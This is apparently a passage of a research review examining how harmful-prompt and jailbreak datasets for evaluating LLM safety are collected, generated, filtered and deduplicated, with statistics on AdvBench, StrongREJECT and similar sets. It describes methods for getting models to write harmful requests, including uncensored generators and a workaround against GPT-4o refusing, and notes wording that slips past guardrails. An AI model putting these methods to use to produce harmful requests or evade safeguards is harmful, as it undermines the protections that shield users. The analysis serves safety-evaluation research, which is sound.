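The prompts that a toxicity classifier misses are unlikely to be random. Lin and colleagues note that people on social media state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a friendly request can have harmful intent. They trained a small classifier on half of their own data, and it found 69% of the toxic prompts and 84% of the jailbreak prompts in the other half. The same type of classifier, trained on six older toxicity datasets combined, found 37% and 5%. A classifier trained on social media will tend to pick the prompts that sound most like abusive posts, which biases the sample towards openly harmful prompts.

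Judgements about harm also depend on whether the labels describe the prompt or the answer. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined the ToxicChat labels and found disagreements over conversations where the answer was missing or the chatbot had refused a jailbreak attempt. These conversations contain harmful prompts but would be labelled safe based on the answer alone. This matters less for collecting harmful prompts, because only the prompt needs to be judged.

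WildChat provides a second check. Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of users' messages and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues looked at messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. A collector who used OpenAI's tool alone would have missed about 42% of the messages that either classifier flagged.

Selection by classifier can determine a study's conclusion in advance. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations in 2.2 million records and found almost no difference in complexity. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's text and the model's answer as toxic. By that definition, a plain request for a crude insult is a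 jailbreak if the model complies. The finding may therefore show only that toxic requests are no more complex than other requests, and it is weak evidence about prompts designed to get past a refusal.

### Who uses a free research chatbot?

Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Zhao and colleagues expected their own users to come mainly from the IT community and from subreddits where people had shared the link. They also suspected that anonymity attracted more toxic conversations. These are informed guesses by people who ran the services, but neither team surveyed its users.

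*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research by Hicke and Tomlinson, who found that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Heavy users can dominate even when most people appear only once. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of the users in a later, larger release of WildChat had only one conversation. That release has about 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, so the remaining users, roughly 5%, account for nearly half of the conversations. The count of users is approximate because the log identifies people only by internet address.

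Some of the "users" in these records are scripts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later WildChat data, caused by many prompts that filled in the same template for tasks such as translation, and it excludes data from September 2024 onwards. Scripts or a few persistent people might also explain why about 23% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with the larger Vicuna model contained a flagged user message, against 3% for a smaller version on the same website. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept duplicates, so a single user repeating one prompt could shift these percentages.

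These comparisons describe chatbot use in general. They give good reason to doubt that the harmful prompts in the logs are typical, but they don't show how a typical set would differ.

### Testing the model or planning harm?

Someone who types a harmful request may want the answer, or may only want to see whether the model refuses. How common each motive is depends partly on the website's purpose. On Chatbot Arena, the part of the LMSYS website where visitors rank two models' answers, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that people came to evaluate models. It describes their conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and considers WildChat closer to people's real needs.

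Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from ShareGPT and from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Most were not jailbreak attempts but general knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do. They give no percentages, and they defined jailbreaks by outcome because intent is difficult to measure in logs. The topics of conversations offer a little more evidence of intent. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, 88.5% were sexual, which suggests that many people wanted erotica and were not planning a crime. However, that figure also depends partly on the tool's categories.

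Consent may skew the sample further. WildChat's users had to agree twice that their data might be published, which gives anyone planning a serious crime a reason to go elsewhere. If such people stayed away, the logs would underrepresent the most severe requests. This is plausible, but testing it would require a commercial service's private logs.

### The logs that stay closed

Companies hold far larger logs but rarely release them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Privacy is another obstacle, because people tell chatbots personal things. Zhao and colleagues used software to strip names, phone numbers and other identifying details from WildChat. Other researchers later found personal information that the software had missed, and the team had to clean the data again. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyses Bing Copilot logs that outsiders can't obtain,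 so it repeats the analysis on WildChat to let others check it.

For *CHILLGuard*, a paper on a Chinese-language guardrail, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained 46,742 prompts that people had typed into working systems run by unnamed Chinese institutions. They say these prompts include many edge cases and new evasion tactics that public safety datasets lack. They also consider existing Chinese datasets too small, too coarsely labelled and short of harmful requests that work by implication, for example through homophones or cultural allusions. These claims are plausible, but they don't compare the production prompts with a public dataset to show that the tactics are missing there.

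Outsiders can't easily make that comparison either, because few of the original prompts reached the finished dataset. Yu, Wang and colleagues kept 3,697 of them, but 3,100 were harmless, so the dataset has at most 597 harmful prompts in the users' own words. They used the rest only as seeds for a model, which rewrote them into 109,312 versions using homophones, allusions, irony and nested meanings. (An uncensored model wrote another part of the dataset from social media posts.) The rewritten prompts may preserve the topics people asked about, but much of their wording and many of their evasion tactics come from the researchers' instructions.

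## Why are harmful requests written by safety-trained models often mild?

A researcher who needs more harmful requests than people have typed can have a language model write hundreds in a few minutes, on any list of topics. But the most capable models have usually had safety training, which teaches them not to write harmful text. Such a model sometimes refuses, and at other times it writes a softer request than the researcher wanted or drifts to a borderline topic. Only the requests it does write can enter the dataset, so the dataset tends to be mild.

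This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Researchers have measured how often one small model refuses to write harmful requests, and they have found individual model-written requests that were harmless, but neither result shows how severe the rest are. Some requests are also mild simply because the researcher gave the model a usage policy to work from, and usage policies prohibit many things that aren't very dangerous.

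### Seed prompts and usage policies

*Jailbroken* produced its model-written test set by showing GPT-4 32 red-teaming prompts as seeds, in random order, and asking for 20 more requests of the same kind. It repeated this 25 times, reshuffling the seeds each time, to get 500 requests. The seeds were examples of both subject and style, and their subjects ranged from vandalising a stop sign and claiming false expenses to making a nerve agent. The researchers also asked for variety in topic and tone, since a model that follows its seeds too closely will return near-duplicates.

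A usage policy gives the model a list of subjects instead of a pattern. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's policy this way to build the Forbidden Questions set, which has 30 questions on each topic. The method guarantees that no topic is missing, but it also weights all topics equally, so political lobbying gets as many questions as malware.

Many datasets combine human and model input. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of guardrails, describes several. For AART, a person writes a high-level recipe that a model follows, and can revise it if the results are poor. For part of AttaQ, a model received a harmful directive and one example question. *SSP-Bench* (2026) starts from existing red-teaming collections and reports of real AI incidents, and aims for short, direct requests that a well-aligned model should refuse. Incident reports should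 keep the topics closer to harms that have happened, although how each report becomes a request still depends on the model.

### When the model refuses to write

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) measured how often a safety-trained model refuses to write harmful instructions. They asked Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a small Google model, to write one 10,000 times. When they asked plainly, it did so in only 13% of the tries. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the 13% includes every response without those phrases, even if the instruction was weak.

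A high refusal rate makes a dataset slow to build, but it doesn't make the dataset mild unless the model refuses severe requests more often than minor ones. If it refused both equally often, the researcher could keep asking and would end up with the intended mixture. Suppose the researcher asks for 100 severe requests and 100 minor ones, and the model refuses 90% of the severe ones and 20% of the minor ones. The dataset then contains 10 severe requests and 80 minor ones, so the severe share has fallen from 50% to 11%. In general, if s is the share of severe requests among those the researcher asked for, and r₁ and r₂ are the model's refusal rates for severe and minor requests:

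severe share of the dataset = s(1 − r₁) ÷ [s(1 − r₁) + (1 − s)(1 − r₂)]

The result equals s when the two refusal rates are the same, and it falls as r₁ rises above r₂. Lee and colleagues report a single refusal rate for all topics, so we can't use their figure in the formula. Developers presumably train hardest against the worst harms, which would make r₁ larger than r₂. But a model may also refuse because a subject sounds alarming. The dataset would then lose overt requests, which aren't necessarily the most severe.

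Gemma's refusal rate is also a poor predictor of other models' rates. GPT-4 wrote all 500 requests for *Jailbroken*, although the researchers may have retried calls that failed. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) suggests that safety training may restrict a model's answers more than the questions it writes.

### When the model writes something milder

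Softening and drift are harder to detect than refusals because the researcher receives a request that looks usable. A model asked for a request about robbing a bank might write one about how banks prevent robberies. Or it might choose an activity that is illegal in some countries and ordinary in others. A search for refusal phrases will miss both, so someone has to compare what the model wrote with what the researcher asked for.

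Two datasets from 2026 include a check of this kind, though neither was designed to measure mildness. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each built around one task. Each set has a harmless prompt, a malicious prompt, a dual-use prompt that could come from someone with good or bad intentions, and four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. The model that wrote them often made the dual-use prompts too benign or too malicious, so the researchers had another model classify the intent of every prompt.

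This shows that a model's drafts can be too malicious as well as too mild, while the usual explanation of mildness predicts only mild ones. However, a dual-use prompt is meant to fall between harmless and plainly malicious, so a draft can miss in either direction. When the prompt is meant to be plainly malicious, a draft that misses will usually be too mild, because it can't be much more malicious than intended.

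*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares harmful and harmless writing by the same model. GPT-5.4 wrote 250 candidate prompts for each of four classes. Automatic checks of structure and content removed 11 of the 1,000 candidates, and a second model rejected another 102 because they didn't match their specifications.

| Class of prompt | Written | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
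| Benign | 250 | 237 | 95% |
| Out of scope | 250 | 239 | 96% |
| Abusive | 250 | 226 | 90% |
| Malicious | 250 | 185 | 74% |

The malicious class lost 65 candidates, more than the other three classes combined. We'd expect this if GPT-5.4 tended to soften malicious prompts until they no longer fitted the class. But the malicious prompts also had to follow particular families of attack, which gave them more ways to fail, and the published totals don't separate the reasons for rejection. These prompts were also attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), and writing such an attack may differ from writing a plain harmful request. The table does show that a 2026 model can write malicious prompts to specification about three times out of four.

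Other recent work also suggests that safety training covers some tasks much better than others. *HarmProfile* (2026) describes getting harmful texts in 15 categories from leading models by working through a list of harms, without adversarial prompts. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often processed harmful material that users had supplied as part of an ordinary task. Neither finding is about writing harmful requests, but both make it risky to assume that current models refuse to write them as often as Gemma did.

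A direct test would be to have several current models write harmful requests on topics of known severity, and to record every refusal. Raters would then judge how much harm a full answer to each request could do, without knowing which model wrote it or what the researcher had asked for. None of the studies described here did this.

### How many of GPT-4's requests were harmless?

*Jailbroken* didn't rate severity either, but it did test which of GPT-4's requests the target models would answer without a jailbreak. It started with 500 requests and removed near-duplicates until no two had a similarity score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left 338. The scores came from TF-IDF, a method that gives a word more weight if it appears often in one request and rarely in the others. Two requests score high if they share several heavily weighted words. At least one of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered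 21 of the 338 requests without a jailbreak, and removing those left 317.

Deduplication removed 162 of the 500 requests, or 32.4%. The check for answered requests removed 21 of the remaining 338, or 6.2%, so 63.4% of what GPT-4 wrote reached the final set. Deduplication removed almost eight times as many requests as the check did, but its threshold of 0.3 is strict and probably removed some requests that merely shared a subject with another.

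Neither model answered 93.8% of the distinct requests, which is good evidence that most model-written requests are not things any chatbot would answer. If safety training had pushed GPT-4 towards borderline topics most of the time, we would expect this step to remove many more requests.

The 6% loss is much weaker evidence about severity. A model may refuse an "evil criminal scheme" to steal a sandwich as firmly as a request about nerve agents, so a set of only overt, trivial requests could also lose just 6%. The check was also partly circular, because GPT-4 wrote the requests as examples of what a model shouldn't answer and then helped decide whether they qualified. Claude v1.3 was a more independent judge, but we don't know how many of the 21 it answered. The seeds probably also helped GPT-4 write severe requests, since they came from the developers' own red teaming and several were very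 severe. A researcher who started from a vague instruction might have received milder requests from the same model.

### What Souly and colleagues found wrong

Souly and colleagues are much more critical of model-written requests, which they say are often repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not really forbidden. They give an example of each problem. The question about cannabis edibles comes from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 model-written requests. It fits the account of drift well because its subject sounds more illicit than it is.

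The medical question that lists no symptoms comes from the Forbidden Questions set. A third example, from AdvBench, treats eco-terrorists as people who attack the environment, though the word normally refers to people who commit violence to defend it. The model seems to have combined alarming words without basing the request on anything a person might want. The request's harmful intent is overt, but it's hard to say what a harmful answer would look like.

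These examples show that such requests exist, but Souly and colleagues chose them to illustrate faults, so we can't infer from them how common the faults are. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that people make similar mistakes, as in the hand-written question about classified nuclear information.

Safety training doesn't explain every mild request. When Shen and colleagues tested six models, political lobbying had the highest average attack success rate of their 13 topics, at 85.5%, followed by legal opinions at 79.4%. A company may prohibit lobbying or legal advice because of the law, its reputation or the risk of bad advice, yet never train its models to refuse such requests. A person who wrote 30 questions about lobbying would have produced mild ones too. The question about symptoms probably has a similar origin, since a company might also restrict medical advice without considering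 it dangerous in the way malware is.

How to fix a mild dataset depends on why its requests are mild. A different model might do better if the generating model softened the requests, but changing the model won't help if the mild topics came from the policy. In that case, the researcher has to choose the topics more carefully.

### How Souly and colleagues built a stricter set

Souly and colleagues' remedy is StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests. They wrote some by hand, had GPT-4 and a second model write others, and took the rest from seven older sources. Despite their criticism, they still used models to write requests and relied on filtering to remove the bad ones. They put the older requests through five steps.

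1. They removed whole categories that models almost always answered, namely unlawful practice, government or politics, and lobbying.
2. They removed near-duplicates. They went through the requests from longest to shortest and kept each one only if it wasn't too close in meaning to a request they had already kept. Because they compared meaning and not wording, this step could catch paraphrases that share few words.
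3. They sent the remaining requests to nine models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, and dropped any request that one of the nine readily answered. A program looked for refusal phrases, and the researchers read the answers that had none.
4. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the surviving requests into six categories of harm.
5. They read what was left and removed requests that were vague, badly posed or unanswerable, along with any whose answer would reveal dangerous and obscure information.

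StrongREJECT includes only 92 of the 1,311 older requests. Its other 221 requests are new, and Souly and colleagues don't say how many of these a model wrote.

| Older source | Who wrote the requests | Before | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Model | 520 | 25 | 4.8% |
| Forbidden Questions | Model | 390 | 35 | 9.0% |
| HarmfulQ | Model | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Model | 100 | 12 | 12.0% |
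| MasterKey | People | 45 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' questions | People | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| OpenAI's examples for GPT-4 | OpenAI | 16 | 3 | 18.8% |
| All seven | | 1,311 | 92 | 7.0% |

The table doesn't support the view that model-written requests are worse than hand-written ones. The four model-written sets kept only 83 of 1,210 requests (6.9%), but the two hand-written sets kept 6 of 85 (7.1%). With so few hand-written requests, a difference of two or three survivors would change that rate considerably, so the comparison can't show that the two kinds are equally good. MaliciousInstruct, the model-written set that contains the cannabis question, kept a larger share of its requests than either hand-written set.

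A low survival rate also doesn't mean that most of the discarded requests were mild. A request could fail for being a duplicate, unanswerable or too dangerous to publish, and Souly and colleagues don't report how many they lost at each step. For example, OpenAI used 16 requests, probably the same 16 that served as seeds for *Jailbroken*, to check GPT-4 for harmful behaviour, yet 13 of them are missing from StrongREJECT. Some may have been too severe. Others may have overlapped with longer requests from another source, in which case the longest-first rule would have discarded them.

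StrongREJECT leaves out many of the most severe requests as well as many of the mildest. Souly and colleagues excluded dangerous information that is hard to find, and they avoided requests with details of child abuse, sexual abuse, animal abuse, torture or murder.

### What a refusal filter leaves out

Requiring refusals from all nine models is much stricter than the two-model check in *Jailbroken*. Suppose each model refuses a certain kind of request 95% of the time, independently of the others. Such a request has a 90% chance (0.95²) of passing a two-model check, but a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of passing a nine-model check. Real models' refusals tend to be correlated because developers train them against similar harms. Even so, each additional model can exclude more requests, and the most permissive of the nine has the greatest influence on which requests remain.

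The filter works well on requests like the cannabis question. But it also removes a severe request in dry technical language if eight of the models refuse it and the ninth answers because it fails to detect the harm. The sandwich request passes if its criminal vocabulary makes all nine models refuse, and only a person reading it at the last step might object. The filter could therefore favour overt wording, which can make a target model look safer than it is.

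The size of this effect is unknown, but it would be fairly easy to measure by counting triggering cues in the requests just before and just after the refusal check, much as *Intent Laundering* counted them in two finished test sets. A clear rise in their frequency after the check would confirm the bias. If the frequency stayed about the same, the models were probably responding to more than vocabulary.

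The filter suits tests of jailbreaks, which need requests that models refuse in their plain form, but not tests of how models handle plain requests, which also need some that they answer. All nine models would refuse almost everything in StrongREJECT if given the requests again without a jailbreak, because Souly and colleagues deleted any request that one of them answered. The deleted requests include those that the models should have refused but answered, which a safety researcher would most want to study.

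The filter also makes the set specific to the models of 2024. Newer models may refuse some of the requests it discarded and answer some of those it kept, so anyone who uses StrongREJECT on a current model should first rerun the plain requests.

Researchers are still building filters that favour explicit requests. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) starts from RedTeam-2K, a collection of about 2,000 harmful requests from various sources, and uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to keep only the explicitly harmful ones. After this step and the generation of answers, 1,492 requests remained, roughly three-quarters. The filter suited the study, which needed clear examples of a model complying with harmful requests, but someone who reused those 1,492 as a general sample of harmful requests would get too many overt ones.

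*GuidedBench* (2025) instead removes questions that seem harmful only because they contain a word such as "illegally". One example is "How do I illegally sell lemonade?", since most of the answer would be the same without that word. To find such questions, the researchers check whether the answer could also serve a benign question without much change. This check also removes dual-use questions, some of which are severe, such as the pathogen question phrased like a student's query.

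## What changes when the generating model has no safety training?

Filtering mild requests out of a dataset doesn't add the severe ones that a safety-trained model declined to write. Researchers who want severe requests often switch to an uncensored model, meaning one that never had safety training or has had it removed. Such a model refuses almost no requests, severe or minor, so the severe share of the dataset should match the share the researcher asked for.

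Whether a model without safety training writes more severe requests than a safety-trained one is largely untested, because dataset builders didn't compare the severity of the two. Researchers have instead measured repetition, which is very common in AdvBench, the best-known dataset written by an uncensored model. The repetition probably comes from the small number of seed prompts, which would make a safety-trained model repeat itself too.

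### Asking for severity outright

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 44,600 prompts with answers labelled for harm. Two models without safety training wrote 77.6% of the prompts. Alpaca3-70B, a Llama 3 base model that the researchers had trained only to follow instructions, wrote 63.6%, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote 14.0%.

For each of 19 categories of harm, the researchers gave the model written guidelines, many example prompts and rules defining three levels of severity, and asked for one prompt at each level. Minor harm is brief, and the victim recovers without outside help. Moderate harm is usually illegal, and either hurts individuals badly or does limited damage to a group. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources. Alpaca3-70B then added background details to the prompts, which would otherwise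 have been short and similar.

Asking the model for severe requests is a better way to get them than relying on the choice of topic. But Ji and colleagues labeled the severity of each prompt and answer as a pair. A severe request with a harmless answer counts as a harmless pair, so we can't tell from the labels how often the model wrote a severe request when asked for one.

Other researchers use uncensored models mainly to save time. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, the study in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro processed harmful material, the researchers decided that searching the web for such material would take too long. They instead used CatMacaroni, an uncensored model with 7 billion parameters, to write 100 questions in each of ten categories. They kept 50 per category after removing questions that were weak or too similar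 to others. CatMacaroni then answered each remaining question five times, which gave 2,500 answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1,357 of them (54%) as harmful, and these became the dataset.

The final dataset therefore consists of answers rather than requests. Two people read 400 of the 1,357 flagged answers and judged every one harmful, so the tool's flags were reliable. The tool did not flag the other 1,143. CatMacaroni may have given harmless answers to harmful questions, or the tool may have missed calmly worded harm, as an earlier version did with most of the toxic prompts in *ToxicChat*.

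### How AdvBench came about

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to test an automated attack. One part of the dataset contains harmful statements that the attack tries to make a model repeat word for word. The other contains harmful requests, called instructions, and is the part most researchers mean when they mention AdvBench.

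Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored wrote both parts of AdvBench. For the requests, Zou and colleagues first wrote 50 seeds by hand. In each round, they showed the model five randomly chosen seeds as examples and asked for ten new requests. Their paper reports 500 requests, while later researchers count 520 in the set they use.

*Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context* (2024) mentions an earlier security dataset, from 2022, that was also called Advbench. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a hand-written test set based on American criminal law, Tseng, Li and colleagues appear to confuse the two. Their text credits AdvBench to a 2022 paper, but their description of it, with more than 20 questions about bombs, fits the 2023 set, and their table credits it to Zou and colleagues. A reader who followed the citation in the text would look in the wrong paper for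 how AdvBench was built.

There is only indirect evidence on whether the lack of safety training gave AdvBench harsher requests. When Zou and colleagues sent 388 of the requests to commercial models without any attack, GPT-4 answered 8.0%, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8%, and two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 answered none. In *Jailbroken*, at least one of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered 6.2% of the requests that GPT-4 had written. We can't tell from these numbers which set is more severe, because the two studies judged answers differently and models may refuse a request because of its wording. But the numbers give no sign that models treated the uncensored model's requests as more objectionable. The examples that Zou and colleagues print also vary widely in severity, from sabotaging a city's power grid to writing a social media post in favour of drunk driving.

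The AdvBench request that treats eco-terrorists as enemies of the environment came from a model with no safety training, so caution can't explain the error. More likely, the model didn't understand the subject well. Many uncensored models are modified versions of small open models, and a researcher who uses one instead of GPT-4 may get fewer refusals but more nonsensical prompts.

### How repetitive is it?

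The simplest measure is a count of requests on one topic. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests concern bombs, based on a search for a single word. If the 50 seeds had each led to the same number of requests, each seed would account for about ten. A word search can miss requests that use a different term.

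*Intent Laundering* includes a fuller audit, which compares every request with every other. A small language model turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers called a request unique if its similarity to every other request was below a chosen threshold, and duplicated otherwise.

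For comparison, they ran the same procedure on random samples of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with each sample the same size as one of the safety datasets. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the matched mathematics problems. They also audited HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which people wrote by hand.

| Threshold | AdvBench requests with a near-duplicate | HarmBench requests with a near-duplicate |
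|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 89% | 16% |
| 0.90 | over 60% | 0% |
| 0.95 | over 45% | 0% |
| 0.99 | over 11% | 0% |

The second row follows from the requests the researchers kept for their later experiments. They merged each group of near-duplicates at the 0.90 threshold into one request, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 and all 200 of HarmBench's. At that threshold, the two sets contain almost the same number of different requests, though AdvBench lists more than twice as many.

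The table also shows how much the threshold matters. HarmBench has 32 requests with a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.85 and none at 0.90. Nobody has established a correct value, so a critic of HarmBench could choose the first and a defender the second. AdvBench does badly at every threshold, but the claim that only 11% of it is unique can mislead. A set made up of five pairs of near-duplicates has no unique requests, yet it still contains five different ones. For counting how many separate tests AdvBench offers, 207 is more useful than 11%.

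The comparison with mathematics problems is probably too harsh on AdvBench. Mathematics problems usually run to several sentences and differ in their names, objects and quantities. According to Tseng and colleagues, an AdvBench request averages 12 words, and many begin with the same few, such as an instruction to write a tutorial. The audit averages the numbers for all the words in a request, so two requests that share half their words will tend to score as similar even if they concern different crimes. The researchers knew of this problem and chose a language model that should reduce it, but they don't report how much of it remained.

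HarmBench is a fairer comparison because its requests are about as short and cover similar subjects. However, it is smaller, and a request is more likely to have a near-duplicate in a larger set. We can roughly correct for this by considering a random sample of 200 AdvBench requests. Any one near-duplicate of a sampled request has a 38% chance (199 ÷ 519) of also being in the sample. At 0.85, we would therefore expect at least 34% of the sample (0.89 × 0.38) to have a near-duplicate, still twice HarmBench's 16%.

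Tseng and colleagues found a similar gap among requests about political campaigns. Similarity reached 0.98 in AdvBench but no more than 0.71 in their own set, whose writers had to make each question different from the others on the same type of crime. A maximum from a single topic is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the audit.

Repetition wastes space and can also make it harder to test whether an attack works on new requests. Zou and colleagues developed their attack on 25 of the requests and tested it on 100 others for this purpose, but a request that nearly repeats one of the 25 isn't really new. They don't report how many of the 100 were near-repeats, but in a set this repetitive there were probably many.

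### Why do a few seeds give so many near-duplicates?

Generating 520 requests at ten per round takes at least 52 rounds. With five seeds per round, each of the 50 seeds appeared about five times on average, and any two rounds had a 42% chance of sharing at least one seed. As Zou and colleagues describe the procedure, each prompt contained only the five seeds and none of the model's earlier output, so the model had no way to avoid repeating earlier requests. They describe no step for removing duplicates afterwards.

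A model also has favourite ideas, and different seeds can lead it to the same one. Suppose it can think of T different requests, picks one of them at random each time with equal probability, and writes n requests in total. The number of different requests it should produce is:

expected number of different requests = T × [1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ]

With 300 ideas and 520 requests, the expected number of distinct ideas is about 247, so more than half of the requests repeat an earlier idea. Another 520 requests would add only about 44 new ideas. In practice, a model favors some ideas over others, which makes the repetition worse and could explain why one topic turns up 24 times. The numbers are invented, but they show why asking for more output adds little variety.

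The seeds also set the style, so a model given five blunt commands will write blunt commands, repeating the same stock phrases for different crimes. *Intent Laundering* attributes much of AdvBench's duplication to such phrases, many of which are triggering cues, and its rewording test suggests that models often refuse because of these cues. Even among the 15 example requests that Zou and colleagues print, two are about how to steal someone's identity, one worded as a request for instructions and the other as a request for a tutorial.

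None of this depends on whether the model has had safety training. *Jailbroken* discarded almost a third of GPT-4's requests as near-duplicates, although it used a different measure of similarity. Lermen and colleagues were dissatisfied with AdvBench, so they built their own test set, for which GPT-4 wrote ten prompts from each seed. AdvBench has about as many requests per seed, so any extra variety in their set would have to come from better seeds, a better model or the seven categories of misuse they chose.

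Deleting the near-duplicates afterwards removes the repetition but doesn't add the requests that the model never wrote. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises a pruned version of AdvBench for having little more than one request per topic. If a topic has one request and the researcher sends it once, the attack success rate for that topic can only be 0% or 100%.

### New material from Wikipedia

The calculation above suggests that two ways to get more variety are to give the model more ideas and to make it start from a different one each time. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took its ideas from the titles of Wikipedia articles on finance, medicine and law, then removed the names of people, organisations and countries. GPT-4o discarded terms that seemed irrelevant to any harm, and three people voted on the rest. This left 2,646 technical terms, over fifty times as many starting points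 as AdvBench had.

GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts about each term, with the summary of its Wikipedia article as background. Choi and colleagues varied the instructions with more than 100 templates and asked for both short and long prompts. Because GPT-4o has had safety training, they needed a workaround to stop it from refusing. Three models from different developers sorted the prompts into categories of harm, and the researchers kept a prompt only if at least two models chose the same category. They then removed near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.9.

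Technical terms can hide harm from a reader who doesn't know the field. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a question about concealing haircuts may be about fraud. In the terms used earlier, such a prompt can be severe without being overt.

Choi and colleagues tested this with guardrails. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a guardrail finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On their specialist test set, Perspective API, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool all scored 0.5% or less, so they found almost none of the harmful prompts. WildGuard, a guardrail built on a language model, scored 84.4%, and the researchers' own guardrail scored 93.3%. When they removed the specialist material from its training data, its score fell to 85.3%.

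These results are good evidence that the prompts don't sound toxic, but weaker evidence of variety, which the researchers didn't measure against other datasets. The same process also produced both the training and test prompts, so the guardrail could have improved partly by learning how GPT-4o writes about these subjects. The specialist material raised the guardrail's average score on public benchmarks only from 85.1% to 85.7%.

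Low overtness can also mean there is little harm to hide. One prompt in the dataset asks about arbitrage betting, which means betting with several bookmakers to profit whatever the result. It is labelled "harmful", though according to the explanation beside it, the practice isn't always illegal. This seems similar to the cannabis question and may have the same cause, since a safety-trained model wrote it. People with banking experience checked the labels in the financial part of the test set and agreed closely with the models, but no doctors or lawyers checked the other two parts.

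### New voices from personas

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also used an uncensored model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but changed the starting point. The model generated scenarios in 14 areas of harm. For each scenario it generated a persona with an occupation, a personality and a history, and then added people whom that persona might know. Finally, it wrote harmful requests in the role of each persona. A politician and a cybercriminal should want different things and phrase them differently, so personas could add variety in both subject and style.

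The result, TRIDENT-CORE, has 26,311 requests. Wu and colleagues compared it with six other datasets, including WildChat and AttaQ, and found mixed results for variety of wording. TRIDENT-CORE had the highest ratio of different words to total words, at 0.18 compared with 0.08 to 0.15 for the others. But WildChat did better on another index of vocabulary, and TRIDENT-CORE was level with WildChat and a collection of human red teaming on one measure of how much the texts overlap.

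For variety of purpose, the advantage is clearer. The researchers had GPT-4o mini sort the requests into 100 types of malicious intent, then measured how evenly each dataset covered them using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of requests in category i. Entropy is highest, at 6.64, when all 100 categories are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same entropy. TRIDENT-CORE's entropy of 6.21 corresponds to about 74 categories, WildChat's 5.56 to about 47, and AttaQ's 5.08 to about 34.

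This is the best evidence that a different way of prompting can widen the range of model-written requests. It doesn't show that personas were responsible, because Wu and colleagues also removed any request whose wording was too close to one already in the set, which would raise several of the wording scores by itself. AdvBench wasn't among the six datasets, so we can't say how much the method improves on using five random seeds. A set that covers 100 intentions evenly is good for finding gaps in a model's refusals, but it gives a poor estimate of how often those gaps will matter, because real misusers presumably commit some crimes far more often than others.

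One of the filters may undo some of the benefit. Wu and colleagues kept only the requests that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, then removed similarly worded ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 71.1% on the prompts in Choi and colleagues' specialist test set, well below WildGuard. An uncensored model playing a corrupt accountant might write the kind of dry, technical request that most datasets lack, and the filter could then discard it as harmless.

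## What do people produce when they write harmful prompts by hand?

A person who writes harmful requests can choose the subject, severity and wording of each one without depending on a model that might refuse or repeat the same idea. The biases of hand-written sets come from the writers and their working conditions. Researchers who write a set themselves usually produce a small one that reflects their own idea of harm. Crowdworkers produce far more text, but a few of them write most of it, and some repeat whatever works. A few experts can also write seed prompts for a larger team to expand with a model's help, although most of the resulting prompts are only partly hand-written.

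### A hundred prompts, carefully checked

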